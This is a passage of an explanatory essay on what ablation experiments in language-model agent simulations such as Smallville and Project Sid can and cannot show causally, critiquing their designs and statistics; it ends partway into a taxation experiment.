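# What ablation studies in simulated AI agent societies can and cannot establish

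## How simulated agent societies work and what an ablation measures

An agent society is a computer simulation in which several agents, each driven by a language model, act on and talk to one another over many steps. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a large amount of it. Software describes the agent's situation to the model and carries out the model's answer. Researchers have placed these agents in simulated towns, markets and games. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) list opinion dynamics, cooperation and the spread of information among the subjects studied. They add that AI safety researchers run similar simulations to learn how AI agents behave towards one another.

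Besides the model itself, most of these agents have modules, which are separable parts of the agent's design such as memory, planning or social awareness. An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system and compares the outcome with that of the intact system. Researchers studying agent societies use ablations to argue that a module causes an outcome such as believable behaviour or cooperation. How strongly an ablation supports that argument depends first on what happens inside the simulation.

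### One step of the simulation

The best-known agent society is Smallville, a town of 25 agents that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. It ran on gpt3.5-turbo, which newer models have long surpassed, but its agent loop is still typical.

A server records each agent's location and current action, along with the state of each object. At each time step, it sends every agent information about whatever is within a fixed visual range. Because a language model works on text, the software turns the map into sentences. For example, if the map lists a stove under the kitchen, the prompt includes "there is a stove in the kitchen."

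One of the examples Park and colleagues give runs as follows. It is 4:56 in the afternoon, the pharmacist John Lin has come home early, and his son Eddy is walking in the garden. That observation enters John's memory stream, a growing list of plain-language records with time stamps. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the software scores each record against the present situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

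Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the record, which leaves about 89% after a game day. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is new; tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current query. To calculate it, the software converts both into lists of numbers (embedding vectors) and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The software then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and keeps the top records that fit into the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

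The software queries John's memory stream about his relationship with Eddy and what Eddy is doing, and the model condenses the results: Eddy is John's son, is composing a piece for a class, and likes to walk when thinking about music. The software then assembles a prompt from a summary of John's character, the date and time, the observation and these condensed memories, and ends it by asking whether John should react and, if so, how. The model suggests that John could ask about the composition. The software rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates a conversation, using Eddy's own memory stream in the same way to write his lines.

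The software then turns the model's prose answer into an event in the simulated world. If the action needs a location, the software prompts the model to choose an area, then a smaller area inside it, until it reaches a single spot on the map. Standard video-game pathfinding then moves the agent there. If the action involves an object, another model call determines the object's new state. For example, making an espresso changes the café's coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". The server updates its record, agents within range observe the change, and the next step begins. One agent's output thus becomes another agent's input, so a small difference can spread through the whole town.

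Modules operate between the observation and the action. Memory retrieval selects which records go into the prompt. Reflection is a set of extra model calls, triggered when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in Smallville. The model receives the latest 100 records, generates three questions about them and writes general conclusions, such as that the student Klaus Mueller is devoted to his research. Planning is another set of calls, in which the model drafts the day in five to eight pieces, then splits these into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues report that without a plan, a model choosing Klaus's next action from the situation alone has him eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

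Conclusions and plans go back into the memory stream, where the agent can retrieve them later. A module is therefore usually one or more extra model calls whose text enters later prompts, and removing the module keeps that text out. Names like "reflection" describe the designer's intent. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and doesn't imply human-like agency.

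Modules are also only part of what shapes the result. Sarangi and colleagues divide a simulator into environment, agents, engine and evaluation. In their division, the agents include the underlying model, its standing instructions, the persona, the memory and the reasoning procedure, while the engine determines which agents act, when and how often. The configuration is everything the experimenter fixes before the run (model, prompts, modules, environment and settings). An ablation compares two configurations that should differ in only one respect.

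### From lesions to ablations

Ablation comes from physiology. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do. Georges Cuvier presented the results to the Académie des Sciences in 1822, according to the historical study *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. In one experiment Flourens removed a pigeon's cerebellum, at the back of the brain, layer by layer. A notice headed *Medical and Physical Intelligence* reports that the pigeon was slightly weak after the first slice and walked as if drunk when he reached the middle layers. It then lost the ability to walk, and finally the ability to hold a stable posture, but it could still see and hear very well. An English review of Cuvier's report, filed under *Book Reviews*, already uses the word "ablation" for this procedure.

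Flourens also had trouble separating the effects of losing the cerebellum from the complications of the operation, a persistent problem with this method. His animals died soon after surgery. According to the history *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?*, he hoped that better surgery would keep them alive long enough to tell the two apart.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with the term "ablation". He used it in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems at a 1974 symposium, published the following year, and by 1988 writers on AI method were citing him for it. He deserves credit for bringing the word into AI, but both the word and the practice were already some 150 years old. Engineers had designed every component of a speech system, yet Newell saw that they still could not tell how much each one contributed to the whole.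 They could find out by removing components, provided that the system could run without them. If the system stops working entirely, the experimenter learns only that it needed the part to run at all.

In an ablation study, researchers run a program with and without a component and measure the difference in performance. Langley (1988) recommended this same method for learning programs in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, keeping the neuroscientists' term "lesions."

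### The effect of removing a module

Let Y be the outcome, a number that the experimenter reads off each run, where a run is one complete execution of the simulation from start to end. The effect of module m is then

effect of m = average over runs of [ Y(full design) − Y(design without m) ]

A positive effect means that the outcome is higher with the module than without it. Each run either has the module or lacks it, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same run. The experimenter can still estimate the average effect, because it equals the average outcome with the module minus the average outcome without it, and each average can be estimated from its own set of runs.

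In a hypothetical village of twelve agents, one starts out intending to hold a meeting at the well on the second evening. Y is the number of the other eleven who are there at the right time. The experimenter runs the village five times as designed and five times without the planning module.

| Condition | Attendance in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 8, 6, 9, 7, 5 | 7 |
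| Without planning | 4, 6, 3, 5, 2 | 4 |

The estimated effect of planning is 7 − 4 = 3 villagers. An experimenter who ran each version only once could have gotten the 5 from the upper row and the 6 from the lower, and would have concluded that planning reduces attendance.

The measured effect depends on the rest of the design as much as on the module. Suppose that without memory the villagers forget the invitation, and one of them turns up on average with or without the planning module. Planning then has an effect of 0. The difference between that and its effect of 3 with memory is an interaction effect, the extent to which one module's effect depends on the presence of another. To find an interaction, the experimenter has to run the village with both modules, with each one alone, and with neither, which Langley called a factorial design. Langley expected the most surprising and interesting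 results in machine learning to be interactions.

What an ablation can measure depends on when researchers remove the module. Project Sid, a 2024 set of simulations in Minecraft, removed modules before the society ran, so its ablations could measure effects on the society. Park and colleagues removed modules only when they questioned the agents afterwards, so their ablations measured effects on the agents' answers.

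### Why a simulation suits causal questions

In a simulated agent society, the experimenter decides which version gets the module, can leave the rest of the configuration unchanged, and can restart the society from the same starting state. This removes the most common problem in observational social science, which is that the groups being compared already differed for reasons connected with the outcome. When a country changes its electoral law, for example, it does so for its own reasons while many other things are changing, and no one can rerun the decade under the old law. The experimenter also avoids some of the difficulties Flourens faced, because ablating a module doesn't require operating on a living subject and a copy of the intact society is always available.

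The effect of an ablation in an agent society is defined using an average because restarting the society restores only its starting point. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and agents magnify the differences as they respond to one another. Park and colleagues chose not to rerun their town for each ablated version because the runs would have drifted into different states. Langley recognized early that experimenters' control over program and environment places machine learning nearer to physics and chemistry than to astronomy or sociology. But Langley's further claim, that complete control usually removes the need for repeated observations or statistical tests, is wrong for agent societies.

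Simulation software also doesn't guarantee that everything else stays fixed when a researcher changes one component. Sarangi and colleagues say that most existing simulators are monolithic, with custom-built components so entangled that an interesting outcome could come from the agents' interactions, the model's training data, the wording of a prompt or the rules for taking turns. They judge a simulator's scientific worth by whether a researcher can ask of any result, "which component is responsible?"

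### Five claims of increasing reach

Suppose the village experiment went well, with many more runs and a clear difference. A paper might then say any of the following.

1. Removing the planning module lowered attendance in this configuration.
2. It did so because the villagers could no longer plan.
3. Planning raises attendance with other models and other prompts too.
4. Planning has this effect in human societies.
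5. Planning has this effect among AI systems that people have deployed.

The formula addresses only the first of these. To support the first, the experimenter needs two configurations that differ in only one place, enough runs to rule out luck, and a sound way of counting who was at the well. An agent society can supply all three, and the result is a real but local causal finding.

The claim that planning explains the difference in attendance is a claim about mechanism, and several mechanisms could produce that difference. In a design like Smallville's, agents store their plans in the memory stream, so a villager who has planned to attend has extra records that mention the meeting. Those records alone may make retrieval turn up the invitation more often. If so, removing the planning module would lower attendance even if scheduling played no part, and a module that merely wrote "there is a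 meeting at the well" into memory a few times a day might raise attendance just as much.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how wide this gap can be even in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor family used in an early Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed, so a researcher could have concluded that one of them was a Donkey Kong transistor. But these transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happens to need in a way the others do not. Removing them did cause the game to fail, but Jonas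 and Kording call the obvious reading of that effect "grossly misleading" and add that the finding would be unlikely to carry over to other games. In a simulated village, evidence about mechanism has to come from logs that show what the villagers did with their plans, or from a version that replaces the plan with other text.

An ablation result can be explained correctly and still hold for only one model. Park and colleagues expected memory, planning and reflection to remain the basis of such agents as language models improved, but their experiment did not test this. In 2023, the retrieval module served partly to fit a long history into a small context window, so a model with a much larger window may need it less. Results can also depend on how prompts are worded. Sarangi and colleagues measured how much the posts of simulated social-media users differed from one agent to the next. Rephrasing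 the action prompt to suggest different goals produced a wider range of results than replacing gpt4o-mini with the stronger gpt4o. Evidence that an ablation result generalizes therefore has to come from repeating the ablation across models and prompts rather than from more runs of the original village.

Applying an ablation result to human societies requires validation, which means using data about people to test whether the simulation matches the real system it is meant to represent. The simulation must also match how people would respond to the intervention. A simulated village with realistic average attendance could still respond to the loss of planning in a way that no human village would. Researchers can't remove planning from a person, so they would have to study the nearest human counterpart, perhaps by comparing people who keep a diary with people who do not. Sarangi and colleagues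 describe the agreement between large simulators and real-world behaviour as weakly evidenced or unknown.

The claim about deployed AI systems doesn't depend on the claim about people, and it needs a different kind of evidence. A finding that holds for no human village could still hold for purchasing agents that negotiate with one another for their owners. Simulated agents are closer to deployed agents than to people in one respect, because both may run on the same model. But a purchasing agent has tools, permissions, an owner who may step in, and often a different set of modules, and it meets agents that other companies built. It also has no instruction to be a friendly pharmacist, as a simulated villager might. Testing whether planning affects purchasing agents as it affected the villagers requires records of deployed agents or experiments on systems built like them.

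## Removing modules only when agents are questioned: the Smallville test

In the Smallville experiment, the researchers removed modules only after the society had finished running. The experiment matters beyond its own results because so much later work builds on it. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a newer simulation platform, describes Smallville as the pioneer of social simulation with language models.

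Park and colleagues ran all 25 agents for two game days with every module working. By the end, each agent's memory stream held observations, plans and reflections. The researchers never reran the town with a module removed, so every version of an agent answered the later interviews from memories that the full design had produced.

### The interviews

The interview had 25 questions, five in each of five categories. Self-knowledge questions asked agents to introduce themselves or describe a typical weekday. Memory questions asked about people and events, such as who was running for mayor. Planning questions asked what the agent would be doing at a certain hour, and reaction questions described small emergencies ("Your breakfast is burning!"). Reflection questions asked for a judgement, such as what to give an acquaintance for her birthday.

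Four versions of each agent answered the questions. The first could draw on all three kinds of record, the second had no access to reflections, the third had no access to reflections or plans, and the fourth had no access to any of the memory stream. Park and colleagues took the fourth version to represent earlier language-model agents. For a human comparison, they hired a different crowdworker for each of the 25 agents to watch a replay of its two days, inspect its memory stream and answer in character. The first author checked one answer from each worker and had other workers redo four sets that fell short.

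Park and colleagues recruited 100 raters in the United States online and paid them $15 an hour for about half an hour's work. Each rater watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent and could read everything in its memory stream. The rater then saw one question of each type with the answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft built to rate Xbox players from their game results.

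| Condition | Observations | Plans | Reflections | Rating | Uncertainty (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | yes | yes | yes | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | yes | yes | no | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflection or planning | yes | no | no | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworker | – | – | – | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No memory stream | no | no | no | 21.21 | 0.70 |

The agents' answers show what the raters were responding to. The animator Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel, an acquaintance, when she had no access to her memories, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she did. Maria Lopez said she didn't know what Wolfgang Schulz liked when she had no reflections, even though they had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested a birthday present related to mathematical music composition.

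The design is a well-controlled test of what stored plans and reflections add to an agent's answers. Each rater compared answers to the same question from versions of the same agent with the same past, so no version could win because its agent had led a more interesting life. The crowdworkers are a weaker point of comparison, because Park and colleagues meant them as a check on basic competence and said that they did not represent the best a human could do.

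### How large the differences are

Park and colleagues report that the full design beat the memoryless one by a Cohen's d of 8.16, "or eight standard deviations". Cohen's d normally divides the difference between two averages by how much individual observations vary. Here the divisor came from TrueSkill's σ, the uncertainty about a rating, which starts at 8.33 by default and shrinks as rankings come in. With only ten raters who had the same preferences, σ would have been larger and d smaller, even though the answers would have been just as believable. The published figures also don't quite reproduce 8.16. Dividing the gap of 8.68 between the two ratings by the pooled σ gives 12.2, and dividing it by the uncertainty of the difference gives 8.6.

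TrueSkill offers a more natural way to express the gap. In the model of Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, a competitor's performance varies from one contest to the next around a fixed skill, with a spread called β, and the better performance on the day wins. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (skill of A − skill of B) / (√2 × β) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. On the scale they describe, ratings start at 25 and β is 25/6, or about 4.17. The documentation of the TrueSkill software gives the same defaults and works out one case: a competitor who leads by exactly β wins about 76% of the time, as the formula says.

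Park and colleagues don't report their settings, but the five ratings average 25.3, which fits the default starting point. On that assumption, the full design's lead over the memoryless one is 8.68 / 5.89 = 1.47, and a rater would prefer its answers about 93% of the time. A rater would prefer the full design to the version without reflection 69.5% of the time, and that version to the one that also lacks plans 58% of the time, which is close to chance. If the full design's 8.68-point lead is divided by β, the closest thing in the model to ordinary variation between observations, the effect size falls from a d of 8.16 to roughly 2.1, still a very large effect. The same calculation for the planning step alone gives 0.3.

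Park and colleagues tested for significance with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes that the groups are independent samples. But each rater ranked all five conditions, so ranking one first meant ranking the other four lower. The Friedman test is designed for such rankings. If the data are 100 complete rankings without ties, the reported Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 150.29 corresponds to a Friedman statistic of about 120, well above the 18.5 needed for p < 0.001. The overall finding that the conditions differ therefore holds. The win percentages may be a little high, since those exact values would have produced a Kruskal-Wallis statistic nearer 180.

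The evidence on planning is shakier. In follow-up tests, Park and colleagues found that every pair of conditions differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers and the memoryless version. Yet those two are 1.74 rating points apart, more than the 1.24 points between the two conditions that differ only in planning. Because every condition had the same number of rankings, the follow-up test depends only on the difference in average rank, so the planning pair must have the larger gap in average rank despite its smaller gap in ratings. That is possible because TrueSkill updates its ratings one ranking at a time instead of averaging the ranks, but it means that the strength of the planning result depends on which analysis one trusts.

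### Which modules the test can separate

Park and colleagues first removed reflection, then planning as well, and then observations too, so reflection is the only module they removed by itself. The 1.24 points for planning measure its value to an agent that has no reflections. Its value to the complete agent could be higher or lower. An interviewer would learn much the same thing from Klaus Mueller's plan to spend the afternoon on his research paper as from his reflection that he is devoted to research, so removing either one alone might do little harm. The order of removal matters whenever modules overlap or depend on one another.

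The paper's claim that observation, planning and reflection "each contribute critically" to believability is therefore too strong for planning. Three kinds of record allow eight combinations, and the experiment covered four. The researchers could easily have produced the other four by hiding different records and asking the questions again. It would have been harder for a rater to compare nine answers carefully, but different raters could have seen different sets.

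The choice of questions also favoured the full design. The answer to "What will you be doing at 6pm today?" is in the agent's stored plan, and Park and colleagues wrote the reflection questions to require the inferences that reflection produces. A version without those records was almost certain to answer poorly. The full design could still fail, because retrieval sometimes missed relevant records. Rajiv, for example, said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy. The test therefore establishes that the modules' text reached the model and improved its answers. It provides much less evidence about whether a module helps with behaviour that no question was designed to test.

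The reaction questions could have helped here. An agent needs few memories to deal with a burning breakfast, and Park and colleagues describe these questions as a baseline, so if reflection improved the answers to them too, that would suggest a broader benefit. But the published ratings pool all five question types, so a large loss on reflection questions alone could produce the same overall gap as a moderate loss on all five.

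Results also depend on how much of the memory stream reaches the model during the interview. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and replaced the original interview procedure. The original retrieved a limited set of records and summarized them, which they found often left out critical information. Their version gives the model up to 1,000 raw records. A reflection condenses many observations into a sentence, so it should help most when the model receives few records. With 1,000 records in the prompt, an agent like Maria might work out Wolfgang's interests from their conversations, and stored reflections might help less than they did in 2023.

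### Would running the town again have shown larger effects?

Park and colleagues did not rerun the town with ablated agents, because the runs would have diverged. They argued that their results were probably conservative, because an ablated agent would not really have followed the same path through the two days. On this view, the ablated agents had a better history to draw on than they could have produced themselves.

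That argument rests on an assumption about B, the believability of an agent's answers. B depends on the life the agent has led, with or without the module, and on whether the agent has the module when it answers.

interview effect = B(life with, answers with) − B(life with, answers without)

re-run effect = B(life with, answers with) − B(life without, answers without)

The re-run effect is larger only if an agent that answers without the module does better when it lived with the module than when it lived without it, that is, if B(life with, answers without) > B(life without, answers without).

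Removing planning only during the interviews plausibly understates its effect. An agent that had lived without plans might have eaten lunch three times, and even an excellent answer based on its records of those lunches would sound strange. But the test could also overstate the effect, because raters judged the answers against the replay and the memory stream of the full design. When an agent without access to its plan guesses what it will be doing at six, its guess can contradict a plan that the rater has just read. If no agent in the town had ever planned, there would be no plan to contradict, and the rater might accept the same guess.

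The argument looks wrong, or at least incomplete, for the memoryless version. That version can't access the memory stream, so running the town without memory would leave its answers about the same and change only the life against which raters compare them. Abigail's claim not to know Rajiv looks absurd next to a replay in which the two are acquainted, but it would look less absurd if the replay showed her treating him as a stranger at every meeting. Raters might still dislike such a life, but they would then be judging her behaviour in the town, which they were not asked to rank. The largest gap in the experiment could therefore overestimate what the same interview would show after a re-run, though only the re-run could settle this.

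### The party had no ablation

Smallville is best known for what happened during the two days. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez knew of her plan for a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. The share of the 300 possible pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (about 222). Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others came.

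All of this comes from a single run of the full design. Park and colleagues didn't run a second town without reflection or planning, so the interview results can't show which modules the party needed. Removing a module wouldn't necessarily have reduced attendance. When Park and colleagues questioned the seven invited agents who stayed away, three cited conflicts; Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest but hadn't planned to come on the day. Without a planning module, the first three might have been free, while some of the five guests might have forgotten the time. Attendance could therefore have risen or fallen, and calling the interview results conservative doesn't help predict which.

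A much simpler model gets close to the party figures. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, asked the language model DeepSeek to decide whether to pass on an invitation and whether to attend a party, then fitted one simple rule to each type of decision. When these rules are run on a network of 25 agents with about six acquaintances each, the news reaches 11.4 agents and 4.5 attend the party. The match is loose and depends on the assumed network. With four acquaintances each, about 7 agents hear the news, and with ten, about 19 do. But the rules contain no planning or reflection, so a party of roughly the right size is poor evidence that Smallville's agents needed either. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the general point that observing a collective pattern doesn't identify the rule behind it.

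Later writers have nonetheless described the interview test as if it were an experiment on the society. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports that removing reflection made the agents' behaviour degenerate into repetitive responses "within 48 simulated hours". A figure caption in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with the finding that agents lose coherence within hours without retrieval and reflection. Both statements could still be true, but Park and colleagues never ran a town with either module removed. The 48 hours may be the two game days of the original run.

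Hiding records at question time is reasonable when the claim is about answering questions, and researchers still do it. In *WorldLines* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep track of a household, one ablated version still stores its records of beliefs but doesn't pass them to the model that answers. But a claim about how news spreads or who comes to a party requires removing the module while the agents are interacting.

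Park and colleagues had a practical reason not to rerun the simulation with modules removed, since their one run cost thousands of dollars and took several days. The divergence between runs is a weaker reason, because an experimenter can average over several runs of each condition. Choi and colleagues did this on a small scale, with three pairs of towns. The two towns in each pair shared the same history on February 13 until just before midnight, when the agents in one of them read a news article about swine flu. The next day's party drew an average of 7.33 guests in the towns without the article, while an average of 1.33 agents came to the café in the towns with it. The histories diverged enough that Isabella postponed the party in two of the three flu towns, and that divergence was part of the result.

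The same design would work with a missing module in place of the article. Newer software makes such branching easier. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), a branched run can rebuild each agent's recent memory exactly from the recorded actions. The branch would still start from a past produced by agents with all their modules, so it would measure the effect of losing the module from that evening on. Researchers have to remove the module before the first step to learn how a society develops without it.

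## Removing modules before the society runs: the Project Sid tests

Altera made the best-known attempt to remove modules before the agents meet, in *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024). The company has since been renamed Fundamental Research Labs, according to Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*. The paper describes societies of between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. The researchers wanted to know whether agents would specialize, obey shared rules and pass on culture, and they used ablations to argue that particular modules made these behaviors possible.

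### Ten modules and a bottleneck

A Smallville agent perceives, retrieves, plans and acts in sequence. The Project Sid agents use a design called PIANO, in which ten modules run at the same time and at different speeds, all reading from and writing to a shared record of the agent's state. The modules include memory, goal generation, talking and skill execution (carrying out actions in the game). An action awareness module compares an action's expected result with its actual result, and a social awareness module interprets cues from other agents.

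Modules that run side by side can contradict each other. In one example from Ahn and colleagues, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby answers "Sure thing!" through her talking module while another module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. PIANO therefore has a cognitive controller, which receives a condensed selection of the agent's state, makes the high-level decisions and broadcasts them to the other modules. The designers choose what goes into that selection, so they can make an agent sociable, for instance, by always including the social module's output.

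The controller complicates any ablation because its decisions shape both what the agent says and what it does. Removing one module changes the controller's input and may alter everything the agent does afterwards.

The report contains five comparisons between intact and reduced agents:

| Outcome | Agents | What the researchers removed | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct items collected | 25, kept apart | action awareness | 5 |
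| Reading the feelings of three characters | 1 | social awareness | 4 |
| Judging who is likeable | 50 | social modules | apparently 1 |
| Variety of roles | 30 | social awareness | 3 |
| Taxes paid | 29 | social, goal and grounding modules | 4 for each side of the tax debate |

The item test is the tidiest because the researchers removed one module, ran the simulation five times and counted items, which requires no judgement. With the full design, agents collected an average of 17 distinct items in 30 minutes, and action awareness improved their progress. However, the agents started too far apart to interact, so the test measured 25 separate individuals rather than a society. The result also depended on the language model, because older models couldn't reach this level even with every module in place.

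### What agents thought of one another

For the likeability test, Ahn and colleagues placed 50 agents with distinct personalities in a Minecraft world for more than four hours, or 12 game days. The agents wrote summaries of the others they knew. A language model scored these summaries on a scale where 0 means hate and 10 means love, which gave each agent's perceived likeability. The same prompt, applied to the agent's own personality description, gave its "true" likeability. The researchers then fitted a line:

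perceived likeability = intercept + slope × true likeability

A slope of 1 would mean that opinions changed one-for-one with personality, and a slope of 0 that they did not change with it. The main result covers agents about whom at least five others had formed an opinion, and an appendix gives results for other thresholds.

| Social modules | Minimum observers | Agents | Slope (95% interval) | Correlation (r) |
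|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5 | 31 | 0.373 (0.269 to 0.476) | 0.807 |
| no | 5 | 39 | 0.161 (0.093 to 0.229) | 0.617 |
| yes | 1 | 46 | 0.365 (0.234 to 0.496) | 0.646 |
| no | 1 | 48 | 0.175 (0.107 to 0.242) | 0.610 |

On the fitted lines for five observers, agents with true scores of 2 and 9 have perceived scores of 5.1 and 7.7 in the intact society, and 4.6 and 5.7 in the ablated one. Removing the social modules weakened the ability to tell likeable agents from unlikeable ones but did not eliminate it. Ahn and colleagues infer that the modules were "necessary for long-term relationship progression", but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

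The slope also mixes two things, how well the observers order the other agents and how far apart they place them. Algebraically,

slope = r × (spread of perceived scores ÷ spread of true scores)

Dividing each slope by its r gives the relative spread. Among all agents with at least one observer, it was 0.57 with the social modules and 0.29 without them, while r hardly differed. In that larger sample, the ablated agents ordered one another almost as well as the intact ones did, but their opinions were only half as spread out. The correlations differ more among agents with at least five observers, but a standard test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.11, even if the agents are treated as independent. That threshold also leaves 31 agents from one society and 39 from the other, and the modules may affect how many qualify. The difference in slope is more robust, since the slope without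 the social modules is less than half as large at every threshold from one observer to eleven.

The clearest difference is in the strength of opinions. Agents without social modules may have formed milder opinions, or they may have written less detailed summaries, since a model scoring a summary with little to go on will tend to give a middling score. Ahn and colleagues don't explain how the ablated agents produced their summaries. If the social modules normally help to write them, removing the modules changed the way opinions were measured as well as the agents being measured.

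Using one prompt for both scores puts them on the same scale. But it also means a phrase from an agent's personality description could appear in the agent's chat, then in an observer's summary, and get the same score again without any insight from the observer. That could happen in either society, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap between them.

A larger problem is that the comparison apparently uses only one society per condition, since each data point is one agent and neither condition has more than 48. If so, the intervals in the table measure how agents vary within a society and can't show how much the slope would change if the same society were run again.

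Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, examined the practice of counting agents as separate observations. They gave each of eight copies of a model a private briefing and had the copies discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same briefings but no conversation. Copies that wrote alone, with the same number of model calls, showed much of the same shift, so conversation was not the only cause. But agents that share a history affect one another's outcomes, and Zheng and colleagues treat each interacting population as a single replicate. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) shows that repetition is feasible at this size. Its framework ran a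 society of 50 agents in ten worlds and measured frozen copies of the agents, which left the running worlds undisturbed.

A test in a single room gives better evidence for the social module because the researchers knew what the right answer was. Ahn and colleagues had three characters talk to one agent, and one of them, Lila, went from affection to annoyance and back. Over four repeats, the intact agent's sentiment scores followed such changes, and the agent lost that ability without social awareness. In a related experiment, a chef gave food to the characters he felt valued him most. The researchers ran it six times but never without the module, so it can't show that social awareness guided his choices.

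### How thirty identical agents became farmers and guards

The specialization test began with a 20-minute run of 30 agents in one village. All had the same traits (independent, preferring to work alone, expressive), knew the same places, and shared the community goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated a "social goal", such as mining oak planks for a shelter. After the run, GPT-4o read five successive goals at a time and named the role they suggested.

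Ahn and colleagues measured the variety of roles by entropy:

H = −Σ p(role) × log p(role)

where p(role) is the share of agents in each role. If all 30 agents are farmers, H is 0. If they divide evenly among six roles, H is 2.58 with logarithms to base 2. With social awareness, the villages had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their roles. Without it, the agents resembled one another and their roles kept changing. The researchers ran each condition three times, and they conclude that agents unable to form profiles of others "failed to specialize".

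How to interpret that depends on the prompt the ablated agents received, which the report doesn't print. The appendix does print the prompt that generated goals in the intact village. It contains the agent's name, the community goal, the traits, summaries of what other people are doing, and the agent's current subgoal. It also forbids the agent to become a builder, and it ends with an instruction to keep the same subgoal unless the agent has none or has already accomplished it.

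If the ablation removed only the summaries, the 30 prompts would start out identical except for the agents' names. A model given the same prompt 30 times will mostly return its most likely answers. If it chose gathering wood 80% of the time, about 24 of the 30 agents would be gatherers. Restoring the summaries tells each agent what its neighbours are doing, but it also makes the prompts differ, because each agent gets different summaries at different times. Either the information or the differences between the prompts could produce varied roles. An agent that reads that several others are farming would need very little social understanding to choose a different role.

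In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) produced the first half of this effect in a much simpler setting. Two copies of a model had to collect eight balls without communicating, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them picked it. With the model's randomness turned off, the pair never finished. Both copies chose the most obvious ball, collided, changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Labelling one Leader and the other Follower didn't help.

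Yuan and colleagues then had each agent plan how to divide the whole job based on the visible scene and take the part assigned by its label. The success rate in their test environment was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when the agents tried to predict each other. Identical agents can therefore divide work without modelling one another, as long as something in their input tells them apart. This doesn't prove that the Project Sid villagers did so, but it shows that varied roles need not come from social understanding.

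The longer a prompt is, the more lines could account for the effect of removing it. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) scored how alike participants behaved in group chats between models, with 1 meaning identical profiles. Groups of different models scored 0.56, and groups of eight copies of one model scored 0.85. Deleting the list of other participants from the mixed groups' prompt left their score at 0.56, while emptying the whole prompt raised it to 0.89. The agents could still read one another's messages in every case, so the list may have been redundant. An experimenter who had only emptied the prompt might have attributed the rise to the missing list.

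The text that replaces a deleted passage can also affect an ablation's result. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) traces one team's division of labour to a single prohibition in its planning agent's prompt. The version without roles lost that division because the replacement text included a request for every agent's current answer, which lifted the prohibition.

The persistence of roles in Project Sid raises a similar doubt. Intact agents were explicitly instructed to keep their subgoal, so they kept their roles partly because they were told to. The ablation may have removed this instruction, which would explain why the ablated agents changed roles so often. If it didn't, the changes need another explanation, perhaps that the agents chose small tasks and finished them quickly. The published material is compatible with both possibilities. The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the researchers'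 own criterion that specialization should emerge "without explicit direction or constraints".

Other parts of the experiment are better supported. Agents in different roles took different actions: artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds, and fishers crafted rods and boats. GPT-4o had assigned the roles from goals alone, so the actions are separate evidence that the goals affected what agents did. The researchers also changed the community goal to a military society or an artistic village, and they say that nothing else differed. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. This shows that changing one sentence in the configuration can change the roles, although it is unsurprising that agents told to create an artistic village became curators.

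### Taxes and the frozen constitution

The taxation experiment contains the best control in the report. Twenty-five constituents lived under a constitution that set a 20% tax, payable by putting items from their inventory into a community chest. Three influencers campaigned either for or against taxation, and an election manager handled the voting. Each run lasted 20 minutes:

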